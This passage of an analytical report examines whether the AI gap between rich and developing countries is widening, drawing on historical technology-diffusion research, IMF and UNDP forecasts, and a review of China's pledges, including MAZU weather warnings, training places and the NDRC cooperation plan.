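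The evidence on firms is thinner. Yao relies on studies of obstacles to adopting AI, mostly in manufacturing, which found that companies in Malaysia and Vietnam lack skilled workers, finance and good infrastructure. The UN's industrial development agency found similar problems in developing countries generally. Such studies help explain why a factory may not adopt AI, but they can't show whether factories elsewhere are pulling further ahead.

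Countries' gains from AI are even harder to measure. Yao cites a 2024 International Monetary Fund study, which estimated that AI could affect around 40% of jobs worldwide, with a higher share in advanced economies, and that poorer countries are often less prepared. The IMF expected these differences to widen income gaps between countries, but workers affected by AI may lose their jobs as well as do them better. The study forecast who might be affected, and nobody has yet measured the result.

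### A divided South

An average for the Global South combines very different countries. Cai and Guan collected figures for about two dozen of them. Four show the range, including Rwanda, the only low-income country of the four.

| | UAE | India | Brazil | Rwanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI readiness, rank among 195 | 19 | 27 | 22 | 74 |
| Innovation, rank among 133 | 32 | 39 | 50 | 104 |
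| People who use the internet | 100% | 65% | 84% | 32% |
| Data centres | 57 | 296 | 214 | 3 |
| First national AI strategy | 2019 | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 |

Internet use is 68 percentage points higher in the Emirates than in Rwanda, a wider gap than the 61 points between high-income and low-income countries as groups. India has nearly a hundred times as many data centres as Rwanda and publishes about 7.6% of the world's AI research papers, yet a third of its people are offline. The Emirates have almost everything that money can buy quickly, but import their advanced chips and many of their models.

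The countries differ least in when they published a strategy. Rwanda's came only two years after Brazil's and was the first dedicated AI policy in Africa. Strategies cost little compared with data centres, which is a problem for indices that reward countries for having one. The readiness ranking, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, assesses governments' policies and institutions as well as technology and data. Egypt gets full marks for policy capacity there but comes 86th in the innovation ranking compiled by the UN's intellectual property agency. In April 2026 South Africa published a draft AI policy and then withdrew it because an AI system had invented some of its references.

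Cai and Guan explain the divisions with four "asymmetries". Two are familiar, one in infrastructure and the other in capital and models. These two determine what a government can attempt. India can treat AI as an industry it might compete in, while a country with three data centres mostly has to ask donors and foreign companies for help.

The other two asymmetries concern rules. The first is in countries' ability to write their own. The European Union influences how other countries govern AI through market regulation, the United States through its companies and chip supplies, and China through infrastructure and open models. A government with enough lawyers and engineers can borrow selectively from all three. One with fewer tends to copy a complete foreign template, and its businesses may face compliance costs before they have built any AI systems. The second asymmetry is in influence over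 international rules. Poorer countries have the most say in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions on AI aren't binding, and the least in the technical bodies that write standards and in the closed talks where governments settle export controls.

Cai and Guan use these differences to sort countries into four groups. Most African Union members put development first and want AI for farming, health and schools. Southeast Asian countries use loose regional guidelines to avoid choosing between the big powers. India, Brazil, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia have enough money or market size to pursue some technological independence. Pacific and Caribbean island states mostly adopt rules and technology from outside. Cai and Guan say that countries can move between groups, and they warn that India or Brazil may speak for the South while serving the interests of its own industry.

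The classification rests partly on judgement. It covers about 22 countries and regions out of more than 150 economies, and the data come from different years. The report is unflattering to Beijing in one respect, even though it comes from a Chinese university and appeared at China's own conference. Cai and Guan leave China out of their table of the South and discuss it alongside the United States and the European Union, as one of the powers whose rules and technology other countries must adapt to. They set no "high" level of capability for the South because almost no country in it comes close to the United States or China.

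Use of AI varies as much as the capacity to build it. In South Africa, AI use reached 23.1% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 21.1%, according to IT-Online, a South African news site. This is well above the Global South average and not far below that of the Global North. In Thailand, which has far better internet access than most of Africa, AI use was only 12.4%.

### Does the divide "keep widening"?

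Thailand and the Emirates show how two people can look at the same figures and disagree about the trend. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, use in the Emirates rose from 70.1% to 73.3% and in Thailand from 12.4% to 13.4%, according to Microsoft's figures in RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026) and the company's earlier report. As a ratio the gap shrank:

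- first quarter: 70.1 ÷ 12.4 ≈ 5.7
- second quarter: 73.3 ÷ 13.4 ≈ 5.5

In percentage points it grew:

- first quarter: 70.1 − 12.4 = 57.7
- second quarter: 73.3 − 13.4 = 59.9

Both calculations are correct. Thai use grew by about 8% and Emirati use by under 5%, but the Emirates gained more percentage points because they started from a much higher level. If both countries somehow kept up these growth rates, the Emirates would reach 100% in about seven quarters, with Thailand at 23%. Thailand would be catching up in proportion throughout, but the gap in percentage points would widen to 77 before it could start to shrink.

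A widening gap in percentage points is therefore to be expected early in the spread of a technology, whether or not the latecomers eventually catch up. Internet access is at a later stage, where the leading countries have nearly run out of new users, so the gap can narrow.

The Global South gained 0.8 points in the second quarter, and at that pace it would need about four years to reach the North's present level. By then the North would presumably have risen further. Thailand, gaining one point a quarter, would need 15 years to reach the United Arab Emirates' present level.

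Xi's premise that the gap is widening holds for AI use if the gap is measured in percentage points. When he spoke in July, Microsoft's latest figures showed the gap rising from 10.6 to 12.1 points, and the next set, published in September, put it at 12.6. The ratio between rich and poor countries' usage rates, however, has stayed at about 1.8. Xi's premise is wrong for the digital divide, which he also mentioned, at least in basic internet access, where the gap is large but closing.

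Xi's case is stronger for the capacity to build AI. The absolute gap in compute is almost certainly growing, and American and Chinese developers still produce most leading models. But much of the evidence measures how concentrated resources are in a single year, so it better supports the claim that the gap is very wide than the claim that it is widening. It also puts China on the leading side of the gap in frontier models.

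## Did gaps in earlier technologies last?

Wide technology gaps between countries can close, so Xi's warning makes sense only if the gap in AI would last. He placed AI alongside the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which invites a comparison with how those technologies spread. Poor countries used to wait generations for a new technology and now wait a few years. But once it arrives, they still use it much less than rich countries do, and that difference has mostly grown over the past two centuries.

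### How late and how much

The economist Diego Comin and his co-authors describe the spread of a technology with two numbers. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. The intensity of use is how much the country uses it after that, compared with rich countries. Two countries that both installed their first telephones in 1900 have the same lag, but their intensities are very different if one later put a phone in every home and the other put them only in ministries and hotels.

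*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries. On average, a technology arrived 45 years after its invention, and newer ones arrived sooner. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person. *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2010), which also covered 15 technologies and 166 countries, estimated both the lag and how intensively countries used each technology. It found that intensity varied more between countries than the lag did and accounted for more than 40% of the variation in income. These shares come from different models, so they can't be added together.

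Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, later extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries, from the mechanical spindles of 1779 to the internet. Their method relies on a regularity in the data. If you plot a technology's use over time on a logarithmic scale, the curves for different countries have nearly the same shape, steep at first and then flatter. A late arrival moves the curve to the right, and lower use moves it down. In simplified form:

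log(use) = a + b × year + c × log(years since arrival)

Comin and Mestieri took the shape of the curve, set by the numbers b and c, mainly from the long records of the United States, Britain and France. They inferred each country's arrival date from the bend in its curve, because a curve that is still flattening quickly must have started recently. The height, a, gives the intensity after adjustments for national income and a late start. The method fails where the records begin after the bend, and Comin and Mestieri discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise.

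Comin and Mestieri compared 17 "Western" countries with the rest of the world. Their fitted trends imply that a technology invented in 1820 reached the rest of the world about 42 years later than the West, and one invented in 1983 only three or four years later. But the gap in how intensively they used technologies grew. The rest of the world used the 1820 technology about 55% as intensively as the West, and the 1983 technology only about 24% as intensively.

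*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo from the UN's intellectual property agency, applied the same method to 31 technologies. The table gives its results for Xi's three examples, using steam and motor ships to represent the steam engine. The last column converts the paper's logarithmic estimates into percentages.

| Technology | Invented | Average lag | Average intensity, relative to rich countries |
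|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years | 62% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 46% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44% |

Fink and colleagues put the intensity in developing economies at 53% of the rich-country level across all the technologies they studied. Their averages seem to include the rich countries, which would make the real gap wider.

These differences explain much of the divergence in incomes. Average income in the West was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimated lags and intensities into a growth model, the income ratio grew by a factor of 2.95, about three-quarters of the actual increase. Lags caused half of the nineteenth-century widening in the model. In the twentieth century, shrinking lags narrowed the gap, but lower intensity in the rest of the world widened it by more. If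 relative intensity had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

Comin and Mestieri did not try to explain why countries' use of technology diverged. Bad roads, scarce credit, protected monopolies and colonial rule could all have limited it. Their work is good evidence that technology gaps can last for a century or more, but it doesn't show whether anyone wronged the countries that fell behind.

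### A worked example

Suppose countries A and B receive every new technology in the same year, but B ends up using each one a quarter as intensively as A. In Comin and Mestieri's model, the long-run ratio of their incomes is:

A's income ÷ B's income = e^(0.02 × extra years of lag) × (1 ÷ B's relative intensity)^(1/0.7)

The 0.02 is the leading countries' long-run growth rate of 2% a year. The exponent 1/0.7 is there because a less productive economy can also afford fewer machines and other inputs, which lowers its output further. B has no extra lag, so:

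e^0 × 4^1.43 ≈ 7.2

A is about seven times as rich as B, although everything reached them at the same time. (The match with the actual ratio in 2000 is a coincidence.)

Country C uses technologies as intensively as A but gets each one 40 years later, which makes A e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as rich as C. Country D has both handicaps, so A is 2.2 × 7.2, or about 16, times as rich as D. Eliminating D's delay would more than double its income, but D would still be as poor as B.

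B's people do get richer. If income per person starts at $72,000 in A and $10,000 in B, and both grow by 2% a year, they reach about $144,000 and $20,000 after 35 years. A's income per person is still 7.2 times B's.

The example exaggerates what AI alone could do, because it assumes that B uses every technology a quarter as intensively. If B fell behind only in AI, its loss would depend on how much of the economy AI affects. Intensity in this model is an index of productivity, not a count of users, so Microsoft's figures for the share of people who use AI can't be used directly in the formula.

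### Countries that caught up

Some of the best evidence for catching up also comes from Comin. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, which he wrote with Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries' use of a typical technology converged by about 4% a year, which would halve a gap in about 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. This is compatible with the long-run divergence, because a country can catch up in telephones while a new and larger gap opens in personal computers.

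Mobile networks look like an exception to the pattern. Fink and colleagues estimate average intensity at 110% of the rich-country level for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G, and conclude that the historical divergence has reversed for technologies invented since 1990. But those three are the only such technologies in their data, and they measured how many people are within reach of a signal, including, for example, a farmer who lives near a 4G mast but can't afford a phone. Their estimate for mobile phones is 43%, although it relies on a data set from 2009, before cheap smartphones were common. As the ITU figures showed, people in rich countries still use about six times as much mobile data as people in poor ones.

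Kenya's M-Pesa, a service for sending and saving money by phone, is a better example of leapfrogging because people use it. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes how M-Pesa brought financial services to rural Kenyans who had never had a bank branch nearby. But the service relied on Kenya already having working mobile networks, people with phones, shopkeepers willing to take in and pay out cash, and a regulator willing to let a phone company try it.

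East Asian industrialisation was a much larger catch-up. Comin and Hobijn found that Japan's rise, and later that of South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, coincided with a sharp fall in their adoption lags. These economies also learned to use what they imported. They had widespread schooling, high investment and access to rich export markets, where their factories had to compete. Economists still argue about how much government industrial policy contributed. Comin and Mestieri's comparison partly hides this success because it counts Japan among its 17 "Western" countries.

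Poorer countries have on the whole been catching up with richer ones since 2000, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington. Comin and Mestieri's income comparison ends in that year, so their figures alone make the present look worse than it is. The think tank lists AI, climate change and the erosion of democratic government among the things that could now stop the catch-up.

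### What forecasters expect from AI

The adoption lag hardly matters for basic AI tools. Fink and colleagues report that the United States accounted for more than 70% of worldwide generative AI traffic at launch but only about 25% a month later. If history is a guide, the income gap between countries will depend mostly on how intensively they use AI after adopting it.

Forecasts of a technology's effects deserve some caution. *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025), a slide deck from the UN Development Programme (UNDP), starts with Thomas Edison's confident prediction that motion pictures would end reading.

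Cerutti and colleagues produced the most detailed estimates. They started with a range for how much AI might raise American productivity over ten years, from 1.5% to 4.3%. They then scaled this for other regions by three factors:

- exposure, the share of workers in jobs that AI could substantially affect
- preparedness, an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation
- access to chips, data and other AI technology, which they assumed to be unrestricted in the main scenarios

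A model of the world economy turned these productivity gains into changes in output after ten years, compared with a world without the AI gains:

| Region | Low scenario | High scenario |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging Asia, Central Asia and Russia | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |

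AI would widen the income gap only modestly, even though the United States gains twice as much as low-income countries. In the high scenario, output rises over a decade by 5.4% in the United States and 2.7% in low-income countries, which increases the ratio between them by about 2.6%. Between 1820 and 2000, the ratio between the West and the rest of the world grew about three times as fast, by an average of nearly 8% a decade.

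Cerutti and colleagues came close to assuming the direction of their result, because they made each region's gain proportional to its exposure and preparedness, and rich countries score higher on both. About 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed, compared with 26% in low-income countries, where more people farm or do manual work. The size of the gains is also uncertain. When they wrote, published estimates of AI's ten-year effect on productivity ranged from under 1% to more than 12%, and all of them predate today's much more capable models.

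Cerutti and colleagues also simulated limited access to AI technology by halving the productivity gains of low-income and emerging economies other than China. Those economies lost about one percentage point of output on average, and the American gain grew to more than three times that of low-income countries. When the researchers instead raised each poorer country's preparedness to the best level in its group, the gap narrowed but did not close.

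UNDP is more optimistic about growth and more worried about inequality. *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) suggests that AI could add about two percentage points a year to growth in Asia and the Pacific, and nearly $1 trillion to the economies of Southeast Asia. Two points a year adds up to about 22% over a decade, roughly seven times what Cerutti and colleagues expect for emerging Asia even in their high scenario. UNDP's figure isn't strictly a rival forecast, because it describes what AI could achieve, but the sevenfold difference shows how uncertain the size of the effect is.

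Schellekens nevertheless told reporters that AI was "heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries", according to Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025). UNDP bases this warning on countries' unequal starting points and says policy could change the outcome.

The IMF returned to the question at a workshop in December 2025, where about 50 economists and AI experts assumed that AI would be able to do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s. According to *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), the participants expected rich countries to gain more whether adoption over five years was slow and uneven or very rapid. The workshop was a structured discussion, and the report's only figures for the gap between countries come from Cerutti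 and colleagues, so it adds expert opinion more than independent evidence.

### How AI could narrow or widen the gap

The best argument that AI will narrow the gap is that it makes expertise cheap. A clinic with a nurse but no doctor should gain more from a competent diagnostic assistant than a hospital full of specialists does, and the same goes for a farmer with no agronomist or a small firm with no lawyer. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the cost of using some frontier models has fallen by more than 99%.

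The IMF's exposure measure largely misses this benefit because it counts the jobs people already have. A country with few doctors has few medical jobs for AI to affect, so it scores low even if its patients have the most to gain. This is a serious reason to think that Cerutti and colleagues underestimate the benefits to the poorest countries. But the nurse also needs electricity, a connection, an assistant that works in the local language, and medicines to give after a diagnosis. Many of the places where expertise is scarcest lack these too.

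The most worrying way AI could widen the gap is by removing the advantage of cheap labour. South Korea and Taiwan began their rise by making simple goods for richer countries at low wages, and many poorer countries hope to do the same. If robots can sew shirts and assemble electronics cheaply enough, companies have less reason to put factories where wages are low. Barhoumi and colleagues expect this to move some manufacturing and services back to rich countries. Cerutti and colleagues cite a 2022 model by Alonso and others in which output in developing countries can fall if robots replace unskilled workers. A poor country would then lose the route by which others caught up, even with the newest technology available from the start. The timing depends on the price of robots, which has to fall a long way before robots undercut garment workers in Bangladesh.

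AI could also move profits abroad. When a company replaces a call centre in Manila with an AI service from California, its customers may get quicker answers at a lower price, but wages that people used to spend in the Philippines become revenue for an American firm. Workshop participants expected a few AI companies and their home countries to collect a disproportionate share of such income. They also thought rich countries would need fewer migrant workers, which would reduce the money migrants send home.

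The IMF model behind the table leaves out most of this. It has no unemployment, and it assumes that nobody owns companies in other countries, so all profits stay in the country where they are earned.

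## What did China promise developing countries?

If earlier technologies are a guide, poor countries will get AI quickly and then struggle to use it as much as rich ones do, for lack of trained people, computing power and money. Near the end of his Shanghai speech, Xi made three pledges, which offer some training but no computing power and no stated sum of money. In the next five years, he said, China would:

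- provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes
- develop "international AI application cooperation centers" with six groups of countries: the African Union, the Arab League, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the BRICS group of emerging economies, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and CELAC, which brings together Latin American and Caribbean states
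- enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that relies partly on AI

The same day, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), published a much broader plan for international AI cooperation. It includes computing power for developing countries but specifies no amounts. Of the three pledges, only the one on MAZU seems to have a public record of progress so far. China's weather agency said it had deployed the system in eight countries by October 2026, up from seven in July.

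### 5,000 places

Five thousand places over five years is 1,000 a year, or seven or eight for each of some 130 developing countries if shared equally. Xi made a much larger offer in his September 2024 speech to African leaders, when he promised Africa alone 60,000 training places over three years, or 20,000 a year, although those were not specifically for AI.

The value of a place depends on how long the course lasts, which Xi didn't say. *中国为世界拿出了一张AI机遇清单* (Wang, 2026) gives the Chinese term as 专题研修培训名额, roughly "places for study and training on special topics". The word 研修 usually refers to a short course for officials or working professionals, not a degree. If the average course lasted two weeks, the pledge would amount to 10,000 weeks of study, roughly what 60 to 80 students do for a four-year degree. A two-week course could still help someone who decides which AI systems a health ministry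 buys, but it is too short to train an AI engineer.

Wang, who writes for the state-run China News Service, compares the training places to teaching people to fish and argues that the talent gap matters even more than gaps in computing power or data. But the same article cites World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 87% of AI models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of venture capital, while low-income countries have less than 0.1% of the world's data-centre capacity. Trainees who go home to a low-income country will find little computing power to work with, which gives them one more reason to emigrate.

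Some leaders who spoke after Xi wanted more than training. Tokayev said every state should have the chance to develop its own digital infrastructure, and Hun Manet asked for fair access to data infrastructure and localised tools, according to China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026). None of the three pledges clearly covers building data centres.

### The cooperation centres

Xi did not say how many centres there would be, where they would be, who would pay for them or what their staff would do. The word "application" suggests that they would help people use AI, in farming or medicine for example, more than they would train new models. In the official English version, China would develop them "with" the six organisations, but the Chinese 面向 is closer to "for", which sounds less like a joint project.

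The choice of partners also covers developing countries unevenly. Egypt could benefit through three of the six organisations, since it belongs to the African Union, the Arab League and BRICS. Pacific island states such as Fiji and the Solomon Islands belong to none of the six, and Bangladesh, Nepal and Sri Lanka aren't full members of any. China may let non-members take part, but Xi didn't mention this.

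The ASEAN centre may not be entirely new. In *让人工智能技术更好造福人类社会* (2026), Wang Junsheng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, lists a China-ASEAN centre for AI innovation among the projects China was already pursuing. Wang doesn't explain how the new centre would relate to it.

Even the deadline is slightly unclear. Xi's sentence begins with "In the next five years", which most naturally applies to all three pledges, but Ng and Chan, reporting for the Associated Press, applied it only to the training places. Xi set no interim targets, so China could do very little until 2030 and still fulfil its pledges.

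### How does MAZU work?

The China Meteorological Administration named MAZU after a goddess who protects sailors. The letters also stand for "Multi-hazard, Alert, Zero-gap and Universal". The agency presents the system as a contribution to Early Warnings for All, a campaign that UN Secretary-General Guterres launched in 2022 to protect everyone on Earth with a warning system by 2027. Xi's pledge runs four years past that date.

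Global Times reporters who visited the agency describe five parts of the system. According to Lin, Yu and Chen (2026), in *At MAZU's 'birthplace,' exploring how China's intelligent meteorological solution*, they are:

- monitoring, which combines images from China's Fengyun weather satellites with readings from ground stations
- forecasting, which puts predictions from Chinese, European, American, Japanese and German institutions on one screen
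- early warning
- impact, which turns a forecast into likely consequences for flooding, crops, fishing boats or public health
- customisation for each country's needs

AI is most important in MAZU's forecasting. Conventional forecasting uses a supercomputer to solve the equations for how air moves and heats up. An AI model learns patterns from past weather records and can then produce a forecast much faster and on much less hardware. MAZU's users can compare the two kinds of forecast and look for differences.

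They have good reason to compare. Pan Jinjun, the agency's chief engineer, said AI models forecast typhoons well but have few examples of extreme weather to learn from, according to APP's *China to extend AI-powered meteorological early warning system to 30 countries* (2026). He said the models must become more reliable before forecasters can fully trust them. This weakness matters because the system is meant to warn people about extreme weather.

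The simplest way for a country to use MAZU is to log in through the cloud, which requires no local computing or storage. China's weather agency can also adapt the system to a country and add local data, as it did with Pakistan's radar observations. In November 2026, the agency launched a self-contained box that runs MAZU locally and can work without a cloud connection, according to Global Times' *China’s Mazu early weather warning box makes global debut* (2026).

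These differences matter if MAZU is supposed to build capacity. A weather office that only logs in to MAZU gets better information but depends on Chinese servers. One with its own equipment, local data and trained staff can do more on its own, though it would presumably still need China for new models and satellite data.

Djibouti, in the Horn of Africa, has used MAZU longer than most. China donated a version for cities in July 2025, and it went into operation that December. On the day of Xi's speech, Chinese officials handed over an upgrade that reduces the forecast grid spacing from 9 km to 3 km, forecasts three days ahead and updates every six hours, according to Xinhua's *China hands over upgraded MAZU early warning solution to Djibouti* (2026).

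Each square of the new grid covers 9 square kilometres instead of 81, so Djibouti, with an area of about 23,000 square kilometres, goes from roughly 290 squares to 2,600. The finer grid could improve forecasts because a thunderstorm a few kilometres wide can be too small to show up on the old one. But it doesn't guarantee better forecasts, particularly in a country with few weather stations to check them against.

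### Did 30 countries already have it?

In April 2026, three months before the pledge, Chen Zhenlin, the head of China's weather agency, said weather services in more than 40 countries had used MAZU through the cloud since 2024, according to Gansu Provincial Government's *China boosts global climate cooperation with AI-supported early warning system*. If the official English is read literally, China had already met the target of enabling 30 countries to use MAZU when Xi announced it.

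Xi surely meant something more demanding than a login. The Chinese phrase, 落地应用, means roughly "put into use on the ground", which fits the adapted versions better. APP lists seven countries that had an adapted version in July: Pakistan, Ethiopia, the Solomon Islands, Jordan, Sri Lanka, Mongolia and Djibouti. Xi did not say whether they count towards the 30, so the pledge could mean 23 new countries or 30.

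The adaptations vary by country. Jordan's version can send warnings in Arabic, and Mongolia uses MAZU to predict sandstorms. Chinese and Pakistani meteorologists jointly developed forecasting tools for Pakistan, which faces monsoon rain and sudden floods from glacial lakes. APP also mentions farming, river management, aviation and "marine services" in Ethiopia, though Ethiopia has no coast.

### The NDRC's action plan

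The NDRC and other departments released their AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan at the conference on 17 July. The complete Chinese text, in Yicai's *国家发改委发布人工智能合作发展行动计划* (2026), is short, with one paragraph for each of eight areas:

| Area | What the NDRC proposes |
|---|---|
| Data | Easier cross-border data flows, secure shared "data spaces" in some fields, and joint text collections in many languages |
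| Computing power | Linked computing facilities, affordable computing services for developing countries, and infrastructure that runs on green energy |
| Open source | International open-source communities, shared models and tools, common security guidelines, and support for adapting open models locally |
| Applications | Cooperation between industries, capacity building for developing countries, and AI in science, manufacturing, medicine, education, farming and government |
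| People | Joint training of top talent, common job standards and skills certificates, public AI literacy, and a shared response to AI's effects on jobs |
| Rules and standards | International technical standards and closer alignment of countries' AI strategies and rules |
| Safety | Shared information on cyber threats, cooperation in emergencies, and work on misuse and on making AI easier to explain |
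| Ethics | Transparency, privacy and human control, action against racism and algorithmic bias, and public scientific goods for the Global South |

The only number in the text is 2030, the year by which the UN wants to meet its development goals. The NDRC gives no budget, no deadline of its own and no list of who will do what. It mentions neither MAZU nor the 5,000 places, although the same government announced both that day.

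The computing power is probably the most valuable item for poor countries, because Xi's pledges omit it and few of these countries can afford their own. The wording is also fairly firm, since the NDRC says it will "provide" (提供) services to developing countries, while much of the plan lists things China wants to "promote" or "encourage". English readers could easily miss this because the summary on the Chinese government's website, Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026), mentions "more inclusive intelligent computing services" without saying for whom.

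The value of such a service would depend on its price and on where the machines are. The NDRC wants to link computing facilities, which suggests that users in Zambia, for example, would send their work to data centres elsewhere. That would still help a Zambian university that can't afford a cluster of AI chips, but the university would need a reliable connection and would have to trust the operator with its data.

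Shared text collections could ease the shortage of digital text in languages such as Amharic and Khmer. But free data flows tend to favour countries with companies that can exploit the data. A country with plenty of medical records and no AI industry could end up buying products built from its own data. The NDRC doesn't say who would own the shared collections or who could profit from them.

Under the paragraph on people, universities, research institutes and companies would jointly train exceptional talent, a more select group than Xi's training places are meant for. Only the paragraphs on computing power, applications and ethics mention developing countries or the Global South. Johanna Costigan nevertheless wrote in the DigiChina collection that the line about scientific goods showed that Beijing "sees no need to be subtle" about recruiting friends outside the West.

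WAICO, the new organisation in Shanghai, may take over responsibility for all this. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list", while noting that the NDRC never names WAICO.

### Earlier programmes

China had been making offers of this kind for nearly three years, and they gradually became more concrete. In October 2023 it published the Global AI Governance Initiative, which set out principles such as putting people at the centre of AI. Later Chinese proposals shared its vocabulary, but the initiative itself offered developing countries no specific benefits.

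In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity building. No government objected strongly enough to force a vote, but resolutions of this kind don't oblige anyone to spend money. China also used the subject to gather supporters at the UN. *China upholds fair, inclusive AI development of world* (He, 2025) reports that in May 2025 China and Zambia held a meeting of a "Group of Friends" on AI capacity building, with representatives from more than 70 countries, including France, Brazil and Ethiopia. Attendance shows interest in the subject, but not necessarily support for China's approach.

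In the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, which followed in September 2024, China offered developing countries technical cooperation and resources. Wang Junsheng mentions the plan alongside seminars that China held with the UN and a digital partnership with Africa. These are the most tangible results of the period before 2025, although he gives no figures for seminar attendance or for what participants did afterwards.

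China announced two more programmes at the 2025 WAIC. The official English text of the Global AI Governance Action Plan describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity" (Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf, *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, 2025). China's weather agency also launched MAZU, a multi-hazard early warning system, and donated the urban version to Djibouti and Mongolia, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China shares multi-hazard early warning system globally* (2025).

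The other programme was the AI Plus International Cooperation Initiative, the foreign counterpart of a domestic campaign to use AI across the economy. The NDRC returned to it in its 2026 plan. Its results are hard to separate from ordinary trade. Xinhua's official commentary *Working together to advance AI for the positive, for good* (2026) counts AI clinics in Saudi Arabia and self-driving technology in Singapore among the worldwide benefits of Chinese AI, but both countries are rich enough to buy such technology themselves.

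### What has China delivered?

Along with its plan, the NDRC published ten success stories, the third such collection in three years. Xinhua's *China empowers Global South nations through AI technology* (2026) describes four of them. One is MAZU in Djibouti. In another, Brazilian farmers use a platform China and Brazil developed together, and their crop yields have risen by 6% to 10%. Xinhua doesn't explain how the platform's effect on yields was separated from the weather's.

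In the Egyptian case, Sherien Magdy of Egypt's National Research Centre used a Chinese AI system to identify more than 30 candidate compounds for antibiotics and food preservation. She said screening now takes a few months instead of two years. This is closer to capacity building than most of the examples because an Egyptian scientist is using the tool for research, though a candidate compound is still a long way from a medicine.

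The Malaysian case is a stranger choice. A Chinese robotics firm upgraded a production line for a rubber company, Seng Fong Holdings, whose chairman said capacity and quality had improved greatly. Labour costs fell by 20% to 30%. This helps the company, but such automation could take away poorer countries' advantage in cheap labour. The line also started operating in January 2025, so it did not result from the new pledges.

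Of China's promises to developing countries, MAZU, an early warning system for weather, has the best record since July. On 26 August an avalanche of ice and rock in Nepal set off a deadly debris flow near the Chinese border. Three days later China's weather agency gave Nepal a version of MAZU for trial use through the cloud, and on 22 September it delivered a customised one, according to *China delivers customized version of MAZU intelligent meteorological early warning system* (Chu and Zhang, 2026). Nepal used MAZU in the rescue effort, with daily bulletins from Chinese forecasters, but the system arrived too late to warn anyone about the disaster.

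By October the agency counted eight countries where MAZU was deployed and more than 50 that had tried it through the cloud. To reach 30 by July 2031, China needs to add 22 countries in a little under five years, or about one every two and a half months. It added one in the first three months, which is close to that pace.

"Deployed" may be an overstatement, however. Sri Lanka was already on the list of seven in July, but it received its MAZU box only on 1 November, and the agency expected the box to enter service by the end of 2026. Djibouti's upgrade had the same target date. Djibouti was using an earlier version in the meantime, and Sri Lanka may have been too.

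The best testimony from a recipient comes from Furrukh Bashir, a research director at the Pakistan Meteorological Department. He told Lin and colleagues that MAZU brought together on one screen information that had been scattered across separate workstations. He also said that it had sharpened flash-flood assessments in the 2026 monsoon and given the authorities extra days to organise evacuations. Bashir is a senior official who knows the system well, so his account deserves some weight. But he was speaking to a Chinese state newspaper only about a month into the monsoon, and he gave no figures for the warnings' accuracy.

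Evidence from other users is weaker. China's weather agency quotes an anonymous Nepali expert who called the products "very useful", and Xinhua, citing the NDRC's collection, quotes an anonymous technician in Djibouti. The Fujian Provincial Government (2026) reports that MAZU's urban version successfully forecast rain over Kampala, Uganda's capital, but its source is the Shanghai centre that works on the system.

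Even reports that look independent often come from China. The China Meteorological Administration, which built the system, wrote the account of the Djibouti handover on the website of the World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency (*MAZU-Djibouti 2.0 delivered to the Republic of Djibouti*, 2026). APP, Pakistan's state news agency, took its figures from the same Chinese agency and credited a Chinese outlet for its description of MAZU in Pakistan. The number of countries using MAZU seems to come only from Chinese official sources. Nobody seems to have published an independent test comparing missed storms and false alarms before and after a country adopted the system.

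Sri Lanka, at least, isn't relying on MAZU alone. In June 2026 it was also planning a nationwide warning and emergency system with India's help (Daily FT, *India to help Sri Lanka build countrywide disaster early warning system*, 2026). Using both is sensible for Sri Lanka, but if fewer people die in floods, it will be harder to tell which system was responsible.

Progress on the other two pledges is much harder to find. China's weather agency has trained nearly 1,000 professionals from more than 100 developing countries and regions in recent years, and in June it started a MAZU scholarship, but both efforts began before Xi spoke. Nobody seems to have published how many of the 5,000 places China has filled, or a site and opening date for any of the new centres. That isn't evidence of failure, because the speech was less than five months ago and agreeing on a joint centre with the African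 Union's 55 members takes longer than giving one weather office a login.

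## What can the World AI Cooperation Organization do?

Xi's pledges run for only five years, and China alone decides how to carry them out. The main attraction of WAICO, the new organisation in Shanghai, is that a permanent organisation could last longer and give the countries that receive help a say in what they get. By November 2026 WAICO had 38 founding members, but China was still setting it up. It doesn't appear to have trained anyone, provided any computing power or issued a standard yet.

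### From proposal to ratification

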